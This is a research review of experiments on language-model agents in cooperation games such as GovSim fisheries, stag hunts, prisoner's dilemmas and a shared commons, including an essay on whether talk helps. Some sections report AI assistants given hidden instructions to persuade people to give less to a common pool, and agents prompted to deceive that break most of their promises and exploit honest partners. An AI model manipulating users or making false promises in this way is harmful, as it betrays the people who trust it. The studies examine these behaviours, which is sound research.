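Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested whether a language model can persuade people to give more or less to a common pool. They recruited 1,283 people online, who played 307 games in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, each player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute towards preventing a flood. The target was 6 tokens per player. If the group reached it, everyone kept their remaining tokens. If not, they had an 80 percent chance of losing them all. Players saw the group's total but could not talk to one another.

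In the control groups, players chose a contribution. In the other groups, they made a first choice and then a final one. Between the two, some read a fixed message in favour of high contributions, and the rest chatted for at least 30 seconds with an AI assistant whose hidden instructions were to get them to give either more or less.

Some assistants tried to raise players' contributions and others tried to lower them. Half of each group adapted their arguments to the player's answers in a test of how people divide money between themselves and others. To get a cooperative person to give more, the assistant appealed to duty and fairness. For someone more concerned with their own earnings, it presented the contribution as insurance. To get cooperative people to give less, it suggested that the other players were exploiting them.

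| Condition | Rounds in which the group met the target, out of 5 | Average contribution, in tokens | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI for giving more, general | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI for giving more, personalized | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI for giving less, general | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI for giving less, personalized | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

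The assistants that encouraged giving had a clear effect in the first round that soon faded. Those that discouraged it had a larger effect, which lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues conclude that an AI can undermine cooperation more easily than build it.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the game. The control groups already met the target in three quarters of the rounds, so there was little room to improve. The general assistant for giving more cut failures by 43 percent, while the one for giving less cut successes by 32 percent. The assistants for giving less also pushed harder, typically suggesting two or three fewer tokens, while those for giving more suggested one extra. The difference in how long the effects lasted is harder to explain in these ways, although a failed round may have discouraged people from contributing in the next one.

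The "selfish" advice also hurt the people who received it. If all five players give 6 tokens, each keeps 4. If one gives nothing while the others give 6, the group misses its target and that player can expect to keep only 2. A player gains by giving less only when the others give enough to cover the difference, and here everyone in the group was getting the same advice. The assistants therefore disrupted the group's coordination more than they taught people to exploit one another.

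Møller and colleagues tested only one game, with five rounds and small groups, and the assistants intervened in every round. They also cite several earlier studies in which AI had little or no effect on cooperation. Their assistants had no tokens at stake, whereas an agent in GovSim that urges the others to catch less is fishing in the same lake, so the others have a reason to doubt its advice.

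## Simulated fisheries and pastures with and without conversation

In the experiments with people, groups that could talk usually showed much more restraint. Piatti and colleagues ran the closest test with language models, comparing GovSim with and without its monthly chat. The chat roughly halved overuse and made the agents' catches more equal, but did not clearly make the fish, grass or clean water last longer. A one-line hint about the sustainable limit had a much larger effect.

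### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, all released in 2024 or earlier. They ran each model five times each in the fishery, the pasture and the river scenarios, with the chat switched on. The table gives the average survival time in months, with a maximum of 12.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Runs that lasted the year, out of 15 |
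|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Seven others | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

GPT-4o had the best survival rate, at 53.3 percent. Eleven of the sixteen models never lasted a full year in any setting.

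In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and setting, all five groups used up the resource in the first month. These groups failed before they could talk, so their runs show only that most models of that generation took far too much when given the rules and a full lake.

The three settings have the same arithmetic, yet GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going all year and ruined the pasture in two months. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the other two settings each involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. That doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture but left the river with no clean water in the first month of every run. The wording of the story evidently affected these models strongly.

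Some groups survived by catching much less than they sustainably could. In the fishery, GPT-4o agents caught an average of only 71 tons each over the year, compared with a maximum sustainable total of 120. GPT-4-turbo agents came closer to that maximum, averaging 109 tons each.

### Switching off the chat

Piatti and colleagues then removed the chat for the four models that had lasted the year in more than 10 percent of their runs. (Their tables call one of the four GPT-4, but its scores with the chat on are those of GPT-4-turbo, and GPT-4 itself missed the cut-off.)

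| Setting and model | Months with talk | Months without | Overuse with talk | Overuse without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0% | 32% |
| Fishery, GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1% | 11% |
| Fishery, Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19% | 39% |
| Fishery, Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 29% | 26% |
| Pasture, GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.0 | 25% | 58% |
| Pasture, GPT-4-turbo | 2.0 | 2.8 | 35% | 74% |
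| Pasture, Claude 3 Opus | 10.2 | 2.3 | 10% | 79% |
| Pasture, Qwen-110B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 57% | 25% |
| River, GPT-4o | 9.2 | 2.4 | 8% | 54% |
| River, GPT-4-turbo | 5.8 | 2.8 | 11% | 38% |
| River, Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 3.8 | 34% | 51% |
| River, Qwen-110B | 3.6 | 3.0 | 56% | 54% |

Overuse averaged 24 percent with conversation and 45 percent without it across the twelve rows. Piatti and colleagues report the increase as 22 percent, which must mean percentage points. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

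The effect on survival was much weaker. Without conversation, the resource lasted about one month less on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). Each agent's total catch fell by about 4 tons, which was also not significant (p ≈ 0.40).

Overuse can rise a lot without harming the resource. If three agents each take 7 tons from a full lake and two take 12, the total is 45 tons, which is within the limit, and the lake refills. But overuse is 40 percent, because two of the five catches are above an equal share of 10 tons. Something similar probably happened in the fishery when GPT-4o agents could not talk, since 32 percent of their catches were above an equal share and the lake still lasted all year. Equality also fell by a significant 4 points without conversation. Conversation seems to have helped the agents settle on a common quota, even where they could have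 kept the lake alive without one.

The one-month average also hides large differences between the rows. Survival was longer with talk in five rows, shorter in five, and the same in two. GPT-4o agents kept the river usable for 9.2 months with talk and 2.4 without, and Claude 3 Opus agents kept the pasture usable for 10.2 months with talk and 2.3 without. Both gaps are large compared with the variation between runs. In the fishery, Qwen-110B lasted 3.6 months longer without talk, but its five runs varied too much to establish that talk did harm. The results for Qwen-110B's overuse are more consistent. Talk never reduced it, and in the pasture it was more than twice as high with talk as without.

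With the chat on, Claude 3 Opus agents used up the river in the first month of every run. With the chat off, they lasted 3.83 months on average. Conversation can't have caused this difference, because the first group failed before its first chat. One possible cause is the instructions. The usual rules mention the monthly chat, and if the researchers deleted that passage when they removed the chat, the agents read a different prompt before their first harvest. The two versions also had different numbers of runs for this model, since an average of 3.83 months can't come from five runs.

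The chat normally opens with the mayor's report of each agent's catch, and Piatti and colleagues do not specify whether the agents still received this report when the chat was off. If they did not, the experiment removed both the conversation and the information about catches. An agent that knows its neighbours' catches can respond to them without a conversation, so a fair test would keep the report and remove only the conversation.

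For three of the four models, communication kept individual catches closer to an equal share, and in a few combinations of model and setting it probably made the resource last months longer. It was not necessary in the fishery, which without it lasted the full year with GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo and more than ten months with the other two models. These data support a narrower claim than the one Piatti and colleagues make, that communication is "critical for achieving cooperation" in these cases.

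### A one-line hint

Piatti and colleagues also gave the agents some of the reasoning directly, by adding a line to each agent's memory saying that if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons, the lake would have fewer fish the next month. They call this universalization, after the idea in moral psychology that people judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

An agent that reads the line also doesn't have to work out how fast the resource grows or divide the sustainable limit by five. In the pasture and river versions, the line gives an amount of 10 units per agent when the resource is full, which is exactly an equal share of that limit. It doesn't include an instruction to stay below the limit.

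The hint increased survival time by an average of 4 months and each agent's total catch by 29 tons, excluding two combinations that already had the maximum survival time. Both increases are highly significant. The table shows the change in survival time for seven of the models.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
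| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

Qwen-110B, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o can be compared directly because they took part in both experiments. Their simulations lasted an average of 6.0 months across the three settings with neither talk nor the hint. Talk raised the average to 6.8 months, and adding the hint to talk raised it to 11.8.

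Agents read the hint before their first harvest but could talk only afterwards, which gave the hint an advantage. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a fishery adapted from GovSim that avoids this problem by opening with a round in which agents can talk but not fish. Running the same models with and without such a round would show how much of the weak effect of talking in GovSim is due to its late start.

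Piatti and colleagues gave the hint only to agents that could also talk, so their results do not show whether it would work without conversation. This matters because, in Moir's experiment with people, knowing the best joint strategy improved behaviour for only one round. The agents with the hint often held back for a whole year, perhaps because they needed less persuading than people do, or because the hint was repeated every month and updated for the current stock.

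### Knowing the limit and using it

To find out why some models did so much better than others, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four kinds of problem to solve alone, with 150 problems of each kind. In the first, the model predicted how large the stock would be next month if every agent took a given amount. In the second and third, it calculated the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock, but only one of these included an instruction to assume equal catches. In the fourth, the model said how much it would take, and any sustainable amount counted as correct.

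These are the scores for six models in the fishery:

| Model | Predicts next month's stock | Finds the limit, told to assume equal catches | Finds the limit, not told | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months in GovSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 100% | 53% | 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 71% | 35% | 9.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 94% | 66% | 45% | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 1% | 1.4 |
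| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 1.0 |

Scores on each test rose with survival time across all models and settings. Scores for choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models, while the other tests accounted for between 69 and 82 percent. The sustainable-catch test asks almost the same question that agents face before their first harvest, so a strong correlation is to be expected. More capable models also tend to be better at all of these skills, so the correlations can't establish which skill helped agents survive longer.

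Llama-3-70B could calculate the sustainable limit but generally didn't do so when deciding how much to take. It found the limit every time when told to assume equal catches, and about three quarters of the time when not told. But when asked how much it would take, it chose a sustainable amount only 4 percent of the time. With the hint, which gave it the limit at the moment of choosing, its groups lasted twelve months instead of one in the fishery and on the river. In the pasture the hint made no difference to how long they lasted, although the model could find the limit there too.

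Claude 3 Haiku could rarely find the limit by itself. With the hint, its fishery also lasted twelve months instead of one, presumably because the hint supplied a number that the model couldn't calculate. The same hint seems to have helped another model by getting it to use a skill it already had.

### Foresight or bargaining

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out how greedy choices would affect the group in the long term. The first-month collapses, the success of the hint, and the two models that sustained the fishery without talking all fit this explanation better than a failure to reach an agreement.

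GovSim's results may understate how much bargaining matters. Its agents are identical copies with the same goal, each benefits from restraint if the others hold back too, and equal shares are the obvious way to divide the catch. Agents that understand this have little left to negotiate, so the standard version of GovSim is a weak test of how well models bargain when their interests really conflict.

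Conversation can also help agents work out the sustainable limit together. In the river version of the tests, GPT-4o found the limit in about 73 percent of the problems. If five agents each had that chance of finding it and their errors were independent, all five would get it right only about one month in five. When they can talk, one agent with the right figure can share it with the rest. This could explain why talk helped GPT-4o so much on the river but had no effect on how long its fishery lasted. However, the errors of five copies are unlikely to be fully independent, and talking will not correct a mistake they all make.

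Bharadwaj and colleagues designed learning programs to look for the catch that would be best for everyone to take. Groups of up to 200 of these programs sustained the fishery without talking, which provides some further support for the foresight explanation.

### Two replications

Two teams re-ran GovSim in 2025. Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, using three runs for each version, and found the same pattern of success and failure. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going for the year, while the older or smaller models sustained it for only a month or two. GPT-4o fished as cautiously as before, catching 71 tons per agent.

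Some of their other catch figures can't be right. Five Llama-2-7B agents whose lake lasted one month supposedly caught an average of 30 tons each, which would be 150 tons from a lake that held 100. The survival figures are a safer basis for comparing the two papers.

Among the new models, DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going all year and caught 119 tons per agent, just under the maximum of 120. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the hint, but with the hint it kept the fishery going for all twelve months and caught the maximum. The agents could chat in both cases, so the difference again came from the hint.

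Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which housemates must make a personal sacrifice to remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. They describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but most models did far better. Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini all lasted twelve months, compared with one or two in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain.

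A simpler explanation may be that a model's habit of picking a large number in the first month destroys a fishery but removes a lot of trash from the house. The agents also discussed taking turns to remove the trash, as housemates do with chores, but never discussed a rota for fishing. They did not always follow the trash rota, so it is hard to know how much it helped.

The second replication, by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, added reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The team tested DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from such a system, and Microsoft's Phi-4. The reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computing power. Their better results would be expected if the main obstacle was thinking ahead, although a model that reasons better may also negotiate better.

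Van Erven and colleagues also varied the hint, from explicit statements to more abstract principles. One variant used the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy. Older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the prompt left the limits implicit. For the older models, much of the benefit of Piatti and colleagues' hint therefore probably came from the number it gave, and the moral question alone would have helped less.

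### GovSim in silence

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the conversation and also deleted the sentences in the rules that announce it, but let each agent see what the others had caught in earlier rounds. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from early 2026, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off. They ran 50 games in each setting, so their averages are much more reliable than those from five runs.

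The researchers compared several templates for instructing an agent on what to consider before it chooses. The table shows some of their results converted into months, with a maximum of 12.

| What the template asks the agent to do | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict what the others will take, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
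| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 10.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Work out how the group should divide the resource | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

With the simplest template, the agents made an error like the one Llama-3-70B may have made. They tried to harvest an amount that would let the resource grow back to full capacity, but calculated as if nobody else were harvesting. In a pasture of 100 hectares, each agent would therefore take 50. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 100 without enlarging the pasture, many agents still asked for half of it.

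Asking agents to predict one another helped in the fishery but hardly anywhere else. Agents often expected the others to take a lot, so they took a lot first. Predicting what other agents will do can therefore have the opposite effect from predicting what will happen to the resource. An agent that understands the lake perfectly may still empty it if it expects the others to do so next month. A promise might help by changing that expectation, but an experiment without conversation can't show whether it would.

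The last template, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, instructs each agent to decide whether the group is sharing one resource and what kind of division this requires, and then to take its own share. Unlike the 2024 hint, it contains no figure for the sustainable limit. But it gives every agent the same rule, so it partly substitutes for conversation.

Even with that template, half of the groups in games of up to 120 rounds had exhausted the pasture by round 12 and the river by round 28. The agents usually harvested almost exactly half of the resource, which was the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole stock, instead of half of it, by five, took about 20 units each, and left almost nothing. Talk might prevent this mistake by putting an agreed quota of 10 in every agent's notes, but twelve-month games would often be too short to show this possible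 benefit.

Yuan and colleagues never ran the same agents with chat enabled, so the results do not measure what conversation adds. The plain agents' 5.6 months in the fishery also cannot be compared directly with the ten to twelve months that the four older models lasted without chat, because the model, the prompts and the amount of randomness in its answers were all different.

### Newer models

Other researchers in 2026 tested newer models in simulations where the agents could talk to each other. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in groups of three and five agents, with every agent in a group running the same model. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a variant of GovSim with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku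 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. It compares groups that can pass laws with groups that cannot. Agents in both can talk, so the comparison tests the effect of adding rules to conversation but not the effect of conversation itself.

*Social Priors* (2026) tested specially trained models in the five-agent fishery with conversation allowed and, like Yuan and colleagues, turned off the models' built-in reasoning. Results without reasoning may understate what current models can do, because the reasoning models did much better in van Erven and colleagues' replication.

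The 2024 experiment still seems to be the main direct comparison of GovSim with and without talk, and all four models it tested are now well behind the best available. There appear to be no published GovSim results for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Models at that level can presumably work out that five agents may each take 10 tons from a full lake. If so, a new comparison would avoid the main obstacle in the early results and show more clearly whether talk helps agents trust one another.

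## Simpler games that isolate the effect of messages

Agents in GovSim can use the chat to spread the right quota, remind one another what each agent caught and make promises. If a group does better with the chat on, it is hard to tell which of these helped. Researchers have therefore also put language models into games with a few possible actions and fixed payoffs. In these games, the researchers know exactly what an agent gains by defecting, and they can change the message, or who seems to have sent it, while keeping everything else the same.

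### One word in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3. In one version, each agent first broadcasts a single word of its choice.

In groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), one-word messages raised the rate at which agents hunted stag from 0 to 96.7 percent. In groups of two pairs, each from one model family, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 percent. "Stag" made up 73 percent of the messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, perhaps because they do not name an action.

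An agent should hunt stag only if it thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 67 percent likely to hunt stag. Four different models may have little reason to be that confident in one another, but exchanging messages can give them that confidence.

Messages can also help players coordinate unusually easily in this game. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting stag, and Aumann's objection to such promises does not apply. The agents were also helped by instructions to send a message that would help them coordinate, which were absent from the silent version. A control with the same instructions and a meaningless word would show how much of the effect came from the word's meaning.

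Madmoun and Lahlou compared this with a training curriculum, in which agents played a series of increasingly complex games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson based on the results, which was added to the agents' next prompt. The final game was a ten-round public goods game. Each of four agents received 20 tokens a round and could put some in a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Agents could then pay one token to take three from someone else.

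| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff, in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One similar game, with a lesson | 199.0 |
| Full series in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| Full series in order, with lessons | 153.6 |
| Full series in order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

After the full series of earlier games, agents ended up with fewer than the 200 tokens each would have had by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. The series began with very short prisoner's dilemmas, and the lessons drawn from them were to defect early. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents earned more than those with no preparation. The harm therefore came from the advice in the lessons, not from playing the earlier games.

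The curriculum was in effect another experiment with messages, which came from an adviser. The two approaches were tested on different final games, so the results do not show that talking works better than training.

### Content, filler and the apparent sender

Lorè and colleagues separated the parts of a message more carefully. They had four small open models play ten-round, two-player games and let agents exchange one sentence before each round. Their main measure was how often an agent switched actions from one round to the next. Across all models and games, messages cut this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 percent.

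Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched between their two actions every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages largely stopped this switching.

To find out why, Lorè and colleagues replayed the agents' decisions with the same history and changed only the latest text. Sometimes they replaced the partner's message with filler about the sky being blue and squares having four sides. They also varied whether the text appeared to come from the partner. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each text reduced expected switching compared with no text. Negative numbers mean the agent switched more.

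| Latest text | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Filler with no sender | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Filler, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |

The presence of a message, its apparent source and its content all affected Qwen. Filler alone produced more than half the effect of a real message. The partner's words had a much larger effect when Qwen could see that they came from the partner. When text appeared to come from the partner, real content had an effect 21 points larger than filler. A remark about the sky steadied Falcon about as much as a real message did.

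Filler that seemed to come from the partner made every model less steady, perhaps because a remark about squares is out of place where a partner would normally send a plan.

When Piatti and colleagues switched off the chat in GovSim, they had no filler condition, so some of the difference they found could come from having more text in the prompt, whatever the text was about. Lorè and colleagues tested much smaller models, though, and steadiness is not the same as cooperation, since an agent that always defects is also steady.

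### Attack or refrain

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game in which two agents choose each period whether to attack or do nothing. A single attack ends the game, much as one month of overfishing can end a fishery. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents do not know how many periods there will be.

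GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games with public messages and 20 without. Attacks ended 65 percent of the games without messages and 42.5 percent of those with them. With messages, the rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never attacked in either version.

Some agents used the messages to propose rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period in advance. This rule would prevent surprise attacks if both agents followed it, but an agent that wants to attack has no reason to follow it. Giving notice lets the other agent attack at the same time, which turns the best outcome into the third best. The attacker also faces no later penalty for breaking the rule, because the game is over by then.

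In another game, a GPT-5 agent answered a cooperative proposal with "Given these payoffs, ATTACK strictly dominates DO_NOTHING. I'm attacking now." The agent is right about a single period, where attacking is better whatever the other agent does. In a longer game, its reasoning leaves out the value of the peaceful periods that an attack would cut off.

Chupilkin attributes the drop in attacks to signaling and reciprocity, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. Agents could not read a message until the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 attacks in games with messages came in the first period, before any agent had read one. Among the games that got past the first period, one of the 47 with messages ended in an attack, as did one of the 29 without, so almost the whole difference arose in the first period. Knowing that a channel existed may have made agents expect a friendlier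 game, or the extra instructions may have changed how they understood the game.

### Honest and deceptive agents in a prisoner's dilemma

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested what happens when some agents mean to mislead. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and differed only in their persona prompts. Neutral agents had no special character. Benevolent agents cared about the other agent's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents cared more about their own payoff and could consider misleading others.

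The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Games lasted 30 rounds, but the agents were told that each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. With those odds, each agent would average 10 points if both always cooperated. An agent that defected from the start would average 7.3 if its partner responded by defecting forever, so two agents that would retaliate this way can both do best by cooperating.

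The program reversed one action in ten at random, so a defection could be an accident. After choosing an action, each agent wrote one sentence, which the other agent read before the next round.

In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. After that, one would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both were defecting permanently. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Across all games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent of the time with them.

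Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1 percent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. The table shows what each type earned per round against each kind of partner, apparently in the games with messages.

| Agent | Neutral partner | Deceptive partner | Benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
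| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive agent earned slightly more than its neutral partner, 1.69 points against 1.55. But with every kind of partner, it earned less than an honest agent would have. Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated which types of agent would spread if those with higher payoffs multiplied. Deceptive agents died out in games with messages, but a population of only deceptive agents was stable in 26 percent of the simulations without messages.

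However, messages did not make these agents very cooperative. Even benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33 percent of rounds with messages, up from 28 percent without them.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of deception inside the model. The deceptive agents' written reasoning did not reveal whether a defection was planned or accidental, but the model's internal activity separated the two perfectly. However, they measured this activity as the agent stated its action, before it wrote any message, so they may have detected only whether it was about to choose "Cooperate" or "Defect".

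### The same agents in a shared commons

In the second game, four agents share a supply of apples. Each round, every agent either harvests or cleans. Harvesters split the apples equally, and cleaners get nothing that round. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two agents must clean to keep it from building up. Once waste passes 15 units, the supply of apples starts to fall, and at 100 units there are no apples left.

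Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one agent of one type among three of another. The table shows average earnings per round.

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Each of the others, silent | Lone agent, messages | Each of the others, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |
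| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 2.07 |

Messages nearly doubled a deceptive agent's earnings in a group of benevolent agents and cut the others' earnings by about a third. Deceptive agents pledged to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested. Honest agents almost never did this.

When the agents could not talk, a neutral agent, which was selfish by default, got ahead of three benevolent ones without deceiving them. It earned even more than a deceptive agent did. Once the agents could talk, the neutral agent's advantage disappeared, while the deceptive agent's grew.

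Messages also led the honest agents to clean more often. Those sharing a commons with a deceptive agent cleaned in about 62 percent of rounds without messages and in 71 to 78 percent with them. The commons needs two cleaners a round. The three honest agents averaged about 1.9 without messages and between 2.1 and 2.3 with them, which was enough to sustain the commons without the deceptive agent's help.

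### Why lying paid in only one game

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent reads "I will cooperate" alongside a record showing that its partner has just defected. One such case could be an accident, but a long run of them is very unlikely to be. The agent can defect in return, which lowers the liar's payoff from 5 points to 1, raises the agent's from 0 to 1, and harms nobody else. False promises therefore soon stop earning anything.

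In the commons, the agents can also see who harvested, so the main difficulty is responding to a lie rather than detecting it. An agent cannot withhold cleaning from the liar alone. If an honest agent stops cleaning, waste builds up and all four agents lose some apples, including the two others who have done nothing wrong.

Since two cleaners are enough, the three honest agents could still have taken turns harvesting alongside the liar. This would have cut the liar's share from all of the apples to half, and given each honest agent a sixth, without letting waste grow. To reduce the liar's share further, they would have had to let the commons decay.

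Public messages can help when they let agents direct their response at a particular defector. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decide whether to donate to one another and post comments about what others did, such as one complaining of "Max's repeated defection". A later partner can then refuse to help Max without hurting anybody else. Harvesters on a shared commons can also gossip, but they can't withhold cooperation from one agent without affecting the others.

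A fishery has the same problem, because agents that respond to a breach by catching more shrink the stock for everyone. In GovSim, the mayor's announcement reveals a false promise, but the group has no way to punish only the liar. A fine or a smaller quota for the liar would make the punishment as targeted as it is in the prisoner's dilemma.

An honest agent that holds back in the fishery still catches its 10 tons, whereas a cleaner gets nothing that round. But the fishery is more fragile, because a lone overfisher reduces next month's stock, while a lone harvester does no damage if the other three clean.

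The two games also differ in ways other than whether agents can punish a specific player. The prisoner's dilemma had two players who exchanged private messages and saw exact payoffs, while the commons game had four players who exchanged public messages and read only a description of how pollution works. A better test would keep the four-player game and add a way to exclude one agent from the harvest. It should also use other models, since all these results come from one small model, and the instructions for its deceptive agents permitted deception.

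### From coordination games to social dilemmas

The stag hunt result would be most useful for fisheries if messages worked equally well when agents gain by defecting, and there is some evidence that they can. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents a public goods game in which each agent had 20 tokens per round and got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed. Averaged over six models, public messages raised contributions from 5.9 to 14.5 tokens, and the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything from 59 to 92 percent.

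The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its contribution from 10 tokens to all 20, and Grok 3 from almost nothing to 19. Qwen Plus went from nothing to about 5, and often broke its promises. Private messages alone helped less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less with them than in silence. Some of these differences may be noise, because there were only five runs per condition. Gemini contributed something 55.5 percent of the time in one set of silent games and 96 percent in a separate set with the same rules.

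Lorè and colleagues found that messages raised cooperation from 59 to 82 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 71 to 89 percent in the stag hunt, and from 70 to 90 percent in Harmony, a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Agents in Harmony have no need to trust or persuade anyone, so much of the improvement in the other games could also come from messages making these small models play more sensibly.

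Agents can also cooperate more and end up worse off. When Madmoun and Lahlou added messages to their public goods game with punishment, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128. Every contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so the higher contributions alone would have raised the average payoff. The loss must have come from agents punishing one another more.

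They also report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview went from no cooperation to full cooperation once they could send messages. That test multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6, so with four players, each contributed token returned exactly one token to its contributor. Players lost nothing by contributing, so the test provides little evidence about dilemmas.

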